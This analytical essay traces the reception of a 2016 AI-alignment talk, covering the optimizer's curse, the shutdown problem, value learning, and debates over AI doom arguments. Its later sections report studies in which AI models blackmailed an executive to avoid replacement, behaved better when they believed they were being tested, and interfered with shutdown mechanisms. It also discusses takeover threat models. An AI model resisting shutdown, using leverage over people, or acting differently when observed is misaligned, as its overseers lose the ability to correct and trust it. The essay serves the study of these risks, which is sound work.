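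The same post considers solving this by giving the machine enough examples of patches that it can infer the ones nobody has written, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. People do learn rules this way, but the machine may instead learn to manipulate whoever writes the patches.

### The optimizer's curse

The New York page also credits James Smith and Robert Winkler with observing the optimizer's curse, which explains why searching harder can make a slightly wrong goal worse. Suppose someone must choose among several options that are all truly worth 0, and estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The estimates are right on average, but the chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, which is usually an overestimate. With three options, an example from Smith and Winkler quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 10 options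 it averages about 1.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. Since every option is worth 0, the chooser is disappointed by that full amount on average.

In this example the curse leads only to disappointment. It does more harm when some options are bad and also hard to judge. Suppose an AI can take an ordinary action worth 1, which it judges correctly, or one of several strange actions, each worth −10, which it judges with a standard error of 4. If it can think of 10 strange actions, the best-looking one will seem worth about −10 + 4 × 1.54 = −3.8, and the AI will nearly always choose the ordinary action. If it can think of 1,000, the best-looking one will seem worth about −10 + 4 × 3.24 = 3.0, and the AI will usually choose a disastrous action. This is also a small example of a context disaster, because the AI judges each action as well as before and has only searched more widely, as a smarter machine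 would.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the origin of the term, describes Smith and Winkler's statistical remedy, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical. If true values typically vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the chooser should divide each estimate by 1 plus the square of its standard error. An ordinary option with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 is then worth 1/1.25 = 0.8. A strange option with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2 is worth 3/5 = 0.6, so the chooser should pick the ordinary one.

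The remedy works only if the chooser knows which estimates are unreliable. If all the errors are the same size, the remedy lowers every estimate in proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. An AI would need to represent where its goal departs from what people want, which a machine with a fixed utility function cannot do. The optimizer's curse is therefore a better argument against fixed goals than against Russell's machines, which start out uncertain about human preferences. Those machines would still need a sound estimate of their own errors, which was the subject of Russell's dispute with Yudkowsky over the off switch.

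### Rockets, space probes and computer security

In his slides, Soares advises treating alignment "like a secure rocket probe", which combines three comparisons. The rocket stands for stress. At Google, Soares observed that although rockets and airplanes both depend on materials and aerodynamics, rockets blow up far more often than airplanes crash, because a rocket undergoes greater extremes and small faults do more damage. Similarly, a method that works for a weak AI may fail when the AI can reason about its operators and influence what they believe. But engineers learned to build rockets by watching many of them explode, and they can measure the heat and pressure a rocket must survive. Nobody has a comparable measure for the strain that intelligence puts on a design, so the comparison supports caution without showing how large the problem is.

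Yudkowsky used space probes to illustrate the lack of a second chance. Conn quoted the comparison in her report, so it is certainly from the New York talk. Engineers can send a probe new software, but only while its antenna and receiver work. Soares described how NASA has three teams write the same program independently and uses the majority result when they differ, so that one team's mistake does no harm. The comparison is weak for any AI that people can still switch off, because they can restore an earlier version and try again. It applies only once a machine can prevent its own correction, so it depends on the third proposition and on the off-switch problem. Yudkowsky later made this dependence clearer in *AGI Ruin*. He attributed the danger to having to succeed on the "first critical try", and did not claim that any of the difficulties was impossible to overcome given a hundred years.

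The comparison with computer security is about search. A program may contain a dozen flaws that are harmless individually and would never combine by chance, but an attacker can look for a way to link them. An AI that searches for high scores can find such combinations without being hostile, because the highest scores often come from unusual solutions. This is the best of the comparisons because it follows from edge instantiation and does not depend on the machines being alike. Its weakness is that security engineers must assume an attacker they did not create, whereas the builders of an AI write the program that does the searching. Yudkowsky himself said that an AI working as intended would not look for ways around its safeguards. In the EconLog post, he also took from cryptography the habit of having other people try to break a code, since anyone can design one that they can't break themselves.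 The technical proposals and criticism called for in the printed abstract require the same habit.

None of these comparisons proves that alignment is hard. Soares said at Google that his main reason for thinking it hard was his experience of working on the problems. The failed attempts to design a suspend button are also better evidence than the comparisons with rockets.

### Machines that learn ethics

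Several speakers at the conference hoped that a machine could learn morality. No transcript records Yudkowsky answering them, so the replies below are reconstructed from his published views.

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, argued from premises he took from Bostrom. In his abstract in NYU's programme, he accepts that nobody can program a complex final goal directly, so a superintelligence must learn what its final goals are. It must then reason about them, which "opens a door for ethics". Software minds can also copy themselves, swap memories and change hardware, so no sharp lines separate them. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would see that no sharp line separates its goals from those of others either, and would lean towards impartiality. He thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just reasoning about final goals while respecting the goals of others, and that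 a superintelligence would be very good at it.

Yudkowsky could reply that a machine that learns its goals needs a rule for learning them, and that rule determines which goals count as correct. A machine trying to work out what its programmers meant by "smile" can reason very well about smiles without ever arriving at ethics. The argument about blurred boundaries is also weaker than it looks. Two copies of a paperclip maximizer can treat each other impartially without giving anything up, since they have the same goal, and humans can't swap memories with either of them.

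Orthogonality alone does not refute Petersen, however, because it means only that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Petersen claims that the machines people are likely to build will probably be more ethical than Bostrom allows. To answer him, Yudkowsky needs the fourth proposition, that people will find it hard to write a rule that leads to the right goals. In the EconLog post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that being wrong about moral internalism was among the surprises that could make the future turn out well.

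Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, wanted to ask how to build robots that can learn ethics, rather than how to build ethics into them. Infants seem to acquire language and an understanding of causes and even other minds through general-purpose learning. Railton added that brains also learn to evaluate, by simulating possible actions in advance and by empathizing with other people or with one's own future self. He wanted to know what starting assumptions and what experience a machine would need to do the same.

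This is close to what MIRI meant by value learning, and a supporter of Yudkowsky would probably object only to the parallel with causes, because events correct a child's mistakes about what causes what but don't correct a machine's wrong values. Railton's proposal requires the learned evaluations to guide what the machine does, so he was not confusing knowledge of morality with moral motivation. But he does not say in his abstract what would ensure that the evaluations guide the machine. Soares's example of how this can go wrong is human evolution. Natural selection acted only on how well humans passed on their genes, but it produced creatures who care about love, justice and good food, and who use contraception.

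Quintin Pope disputes this example in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected for caring about it. It could not select against a taste for ice cream either, because ice cream did not yet exist. AI systems are exposed to human values directly in their training, and developers can penalize behaviour they dislike. Pope's objection seriously weakens the comparison with evolution and makes Railton's programme look more promising than it did in 2016. It leaves the smile fable mostly intact, because the programmers in the fable also penalized what they disliked, and the machine switched to behaviour they had not yet seen.

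Wendell Wallach, a Yale bioethicist, objected to what he saw as a concerted effort to replace the languages of ethics with talk of "value alignment". He compared it to Enlightenment writers replacing "soul" with "self". He conceded that moral philosophy had failed to produce a procedure for making moral judgements, and thought that engineers who wanted one usually turned to utilitarianism. He asked what people would lose if they gave up the older languages.

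The problem Yudkowsky described arises even for tasks that raise no moral question, such as filling a cauldron, which nobody could specify safely. For ethics, he proposed extrapolated volition on his New York page. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and he offered it both as an eventual target for a powerful AI and as an account of what moral claims mean. That account keeps the word "right" and defines it. It also gives him another reply to Petersen. If what is right depends on what humans would want on reflection, a machine that starts with other goals and reflects on them will find out only what it would want itself.

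Wallach's objection still has merit here. Before engineers could define "what everyone would mostly agree on wanting", they would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate and which changes to a person count as knowing more rather than becoming someone else, and those are ethical questions. Yudkowsky would attempt extrapolated volition only once people were very confident that they could align a machine with a complicated target, so the first AI could do its work before anyone had answered those questions.

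## How the talk and its argument were received, 2016 to 2026

Few people wrote about the talk itself, but its argument has had critics and defenders ever since. Most of them were responding to the Stanford lecture, Soares's version or Yudkowsky's later essays, so their replies are evidence of how people judged the argument, not of what the New York audience thought.

### Reactions to the talk

The only eyewitness account of the audience's mood is a few sentences in John Horgan's column for Scientific American. While Yudkowsky was explaining how hard it might be to turn off a superintelligent machine, a message from NYU's wireless network kept covering his slides. "I don't know how to turn off the Internet!" he wailed, and people laughed. A technician jumped onto the stage and fixed it with a couple of keystrokes. Horgan enjoyed the irony. But Yudkowsky's machine would be hard to turn off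 because it has a goal that being turned off would frustrate, and the network had no such goal.

Horgan's column came out within a week of the conference. Dave Farber forwarded Horgan's notice of it to a mailing list on 22 October, in *report on "Ethics of AI"* (2016). Horgan wrote the column as a plan for an imaginary AI assistant that shares his scepticism. He wrote that this assistant might argue that the worries of "Bostrom and other speakers" about misaligned superintelligence are so hypothetical that they're silly. It would worry more about the gap between the goals of ordinary citizens and those of the companies and agencies building AI. Horgan did not discuss Yudkowsky's reason for calling the question of control moot until somebody solves alignment.

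Horgan also reported doubts from others at the conference. LeCun pointed out that even the most praised deep-learning programs still needed humans to tell them whether they were right. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that computers lacked a child's common sense and couldn't pick out the good and bad guys in a film, as any teenager can. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, speaking from the audience, warned that thousands of years of ethical inquiry had produced profound disagreement. LeCun and Marcus were describing the programs of 2016, so their remarks bear on when advanced AI might arrive, a question Yudkowsky's argument leaves open. Nagel's warning concerns the choice of values, which Yudkowsky had set aside by assuming that everyone agreed on a sensible task.

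Other accounts add little. The blog 33rd Square, which reprinted the abstracts, copied its description of LeCun's remarks from Horgan. Wolfram published his own talk on 17 October without mentioning Yudkowsky's, although he had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argued that any finite set of laws for AI will have unintended consequences, because often the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it. He still wanted an "AI Constitution" with many detailed provisions, written in a language that computers can process. Those provisions could fail in the same way as the patches on Yudkowsky's smile machine.

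### Soares's talk and the Oxford volume

MIRI put most of its effort into the longer Stanford lecture. In December 2016 it published an abridged transcript of that lecture and mentioned the New York talk only as something readers might also like. Soares (2017) said the Stanford lecture inspired his talk at Google, which the Future of Life Institute republished on 18 April.

At Google, Soares added a test of whether researchers understand a problem, which is whether they could solve it with an unlimited computer. They could solve chess by having the computer search every possible game and work backwards from the wins. In MIRI's transcript, Soares says he could not use such a computer to build a smarter-than-human AI that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. The test explains why MIRI was working on mathematics instead of waiting for better machines. It is less persuasive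 as a measure of difficulty, because engineers often build things that work before anyone can explain them.

The book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Liao edited for Oxford University Press in 2020, "emerged in part" from the NYU conference, according to a note in the volume. Yudkowsky's talk is not among its seventeen essays, but the book includes MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which he co-wrote with Taylor and others. The agenda covers eight areas of research, including how to train a system to take actions that human overseers can meaningfully assess, and which objectives would give it a reason to avoid large side effects.

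Soares had connected three of these areas to the cauldron. Mild optimization is meant to keep the broom from trying too hard, conservatism to keep it away from absurd strategies, and impact measures to prevent large consequences that nobody expected. The chapter therefore describes research that might prevent the flood, but the book leaves out the fable and the suspend buttons, which were Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the research necessary.

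Wendell Wallach developed his objection to the language of value alignment in a chapter with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the volume containing the chapter, Symons (2025) quotes their central claim that observing people may reveal their preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". They want machines that actually possess virtues. Symons shares their worry, and points out that anyone who picks the material from which a machine learns has already made moral choices, such as whether to include racist forums. He also admits that it isn't clear how a machine-learning model could embody a virtue. The objection is serious for any plan to derive ethics from human behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the talk's example of Mickey Mouse and the cauldron, because everybody knows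 what Mickey wants.

Symons does not discuss MIRI's chapter. He thought that AI ethics had moved from speculating about superintelligence to studying effects that people could already see, which describes academic philosophy fairly well. He also thought that several chapters in the volume arguably relied on unrealistic predictions that superintelligence would arrive soon. That claim was already doubtful when he published it in January 2025, and AI progress since then has made it hard to defend.

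### Chalmers asks for premises

Some philosophers took up the argument, and several complained that they couldn't find it stated. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examined what they called the standard argument for existential risk from AI and judged it unsound because they thought it used "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, and that would include the ability to reflect on its goals, whereas orthogonality is plausible only for skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A defender can answer that this skill is dangerous enough, because a machine that plans, invents and persuades better than people can overpower them without reflecting on whether its goal is worthwhile.

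In 2023 David Chalmers, who had chaired Yudkowsky's session in New York, asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky sent lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers replied that he saw "no clear central chain of reasoning" in them, and eventually suggested a formulation himself. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023), Jonathan Erhardt thought the two men partly talked past each other.

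Rob Bensinger of MIRI supplied another. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, warned that people had reached the conclusion from many pieces of evidence and not by deduction. His argument concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do. It has five premises:

1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
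2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value it.
3. Without such breakthroughs or worldwide coordination, developers will soon make them capable of killing everyone.
4. If the breakthroughs and the coordination are both very unlikely to come in time, then given the first three premises, early systems will very likely kill everyone.
5. They are both very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger's first three points correspond roughly to the propositions in Soares's slides. The fifth, a forecast about researchers and governments, is new and changes the conclusion. Soares had said at Google that his four propositions "don't mean that we're screwed", only that the problem was critically important. Bensinger needed the forecast to conclude that catastrophe was probable, and someone can accept everything in the New York talk while rejecting that forecast.

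Erhardt's own version is shorter and has a different weakness. He reasons that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable method of choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one. This follows only if the method picks more or less at random, because a method that often misses its target may still land near it. Erhardt uses the same comparison with natural selection as Soares to argue that machine learning misses badly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had already suggested that animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers, like breeders, choose which behaviour to encourage. Breeders have produced friendly dogs, but they have never had to control an animal more intelligent than humans.

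### Later work on shutdown

Philosophers have made more progress on the off switch, perhaps because MIRI had stated that problem precisely. Elliott Thornley, who had criticized coherence theorems a year earlier, proved three theorems about it in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). They show that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up other things they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more.

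Thornley's proposed remedy uses the preferential gaps that he had defended against the coherence argument. Suppose people may shut a broom down at noon or at six o'clock. Among results that end at noon, the broom prefers three full cauldrons to two, and among results that end at six o'clock, it prefers seven to six. But it has no preference between any result that ends at noon and any that ends at six o'clock. Exact indifference would not work, because a broom that was indifferent between three cauldrons by noon and six by the later time would prefer seven by then to three by noon, and so would gain by delaying the shutdown. A broom with a preferential gap still has no preference between the two results when the later one includes an extra cauldron.

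If hiding the button takes as long as filling one cauldron, a broom that hides it will have filled one cauldron fewer than it could have, whether people stop it at noon or at six. The broom therefore leaves the button alone. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents to choose in roughly this way, but nobody has shown that a very capable system would still do so. The proposal also makes the dispute over coherence matter in practice, which it did not in 2016. If every advanced agent had to have a utility function, as Yudkowsky suggested at Stanford, no advanced agent could have these gaps in its preferences.

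Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson took the opposite approach in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024). They proposed building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and getting work out of it by making shutdown the reward for completing a task. If such an AI became able to escape control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would also warn its makers. MIRI had treated a broom whose goal is to have its button pressed as a failure, since it might frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson accept some of that risk, since people can at least end the threat by fulfilling the AI's goal, which isn't true of an AI whose goal is to survive.

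### What language models changed

Language models soon made Marcus's film example out of date and raised a question about Yudkowsky's examples too. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it had before. His evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what users meant, even where their words allowed another reading. Barnett cited Soares's cauldron and a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, almost certainly the Stanford lecture, since he referred readers to its transcript. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

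Barnett accepted that MIRI had never thought a very clever AI would fail to understand human values. His narrower problem was to produce an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that understood human values would not necessarily provide one, because it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answered openly, he argued, so people could soon use a model like it as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he agreed that making a machine care was a separate task.

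Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because somebody has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared GPT-4's success to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, but admitted that he had not foreseen GPT-4. Barnett complained that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

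The older texts support both men in part. Six years earlier, Soares had said at Google that an AI's knowledge of human language would not "leak out" into its objective, which is Yudkowsky's distinction. But Soares had also named the terms missing from the broom's function as the first difficulty. Barnett quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability before AI could match humans in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. On that timetable, no one could have used a language model to help state a goal before it was too late. Barnett was right that people had gained a tool MIRI had not planned for.

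Other commenters disputed how useful the tool is. One pointed out that "ask GPT-4 what's good" and "phone a stranger and ask" are both short instructions, but neither makes a machine care about the answer. Another replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. A third observed that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so GPT-4's good answers don't show that the right goal has become easier to specify relative to the wrong ones.

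A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and restated his point. He recalled that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and said that language models usually don't treat instructions that way. This is correct for ordinary use, and it makes the broom a poor model of how a chatbot interprets a request. If Quintin Pope read him correctly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky also misjudged the technology in 2023, when he doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT were reliable enough to contribute much to the economy. Pope was more optimistic, and he turned out to be right.

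The difference between knowing values and acting on them has since appeared in tests. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, put 16 leading models from several developers to work in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

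This is the gap Yudkowsky described in his reply to Barnett. The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted power or had lasting goals, and the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, blackmailed much less often when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is, and in the smile fable good behaviour under observation is the weakest evidence of safety.

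Tests of shutdown have been similarly hard to interpret. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined one such result and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Mickey's broom, with its original utility function, would have resisted however clearly he worded the order. The models behaved more as if they had been given conflicting instructions, but a safe off switch should not depend on careful wording.

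### From research to a halt

In 2016 Yudkowsky called for a lasting practice of making and criticizing technical proposals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without seeking its own shutdown. He also lowered the standard he expected developers to miss, from perfect alignment to using existing techniques to produce a powerful AI that would not kill literally everyone. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for governments to shut down the training of large AI systems. He and Soares made the same case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

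Yudkowsky's demand for a halt follows from beliefs he held in 2016, together with a judgement that the research would not succeed in time. He had wanted developers to do almost anything to avoid arms races, and he believed they had started one. The judgement about time, Bensinger's fifth premise, relies more on the record of companies and governments than on the talk's broom example.

Barnett criticized the argument again in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to answer, much as Chalmers had found two years earlier, so they answer the book. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and they open by observing that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their charge that the argument is unfalsifiable is partly fair. Nobody can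 safely test a claim about a machine too powerful to stop, and if supporters count both good and bad behaviour by today's models as confirmation, neither confirms anything. But some steps in the argument could be shown false. If the models in Anthropic's study had always held back once they recognized that blackmail was wrong, that would have counted against Yudkowsky's distinction.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe machine must share human values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that it mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, much as an honest person doesn't calculate the consequences before refusing to steal. Its other motives could be quite alien, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. This is a much easier target than Mickey's whole utility function. It also resembles the penalties that Soares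 and colleagues rejected in 2015 because a machine might find ways around them. Carlsmith concedes that his reply leaves some standard concerns unanswered.

The physicist Michael Nielsen recommended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and gave it five stars, but he saw significant holes in its central argument. His main objection, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was that even a superintelligence that people can control would be extremely destabilizing at best. This worry concerns what happens after somebody has solved alignment, which Yudkowsky's 2016 abstract did not cover. It gives people a reason to support a halt even if they think Yudkowsky was wrong about the engineering.
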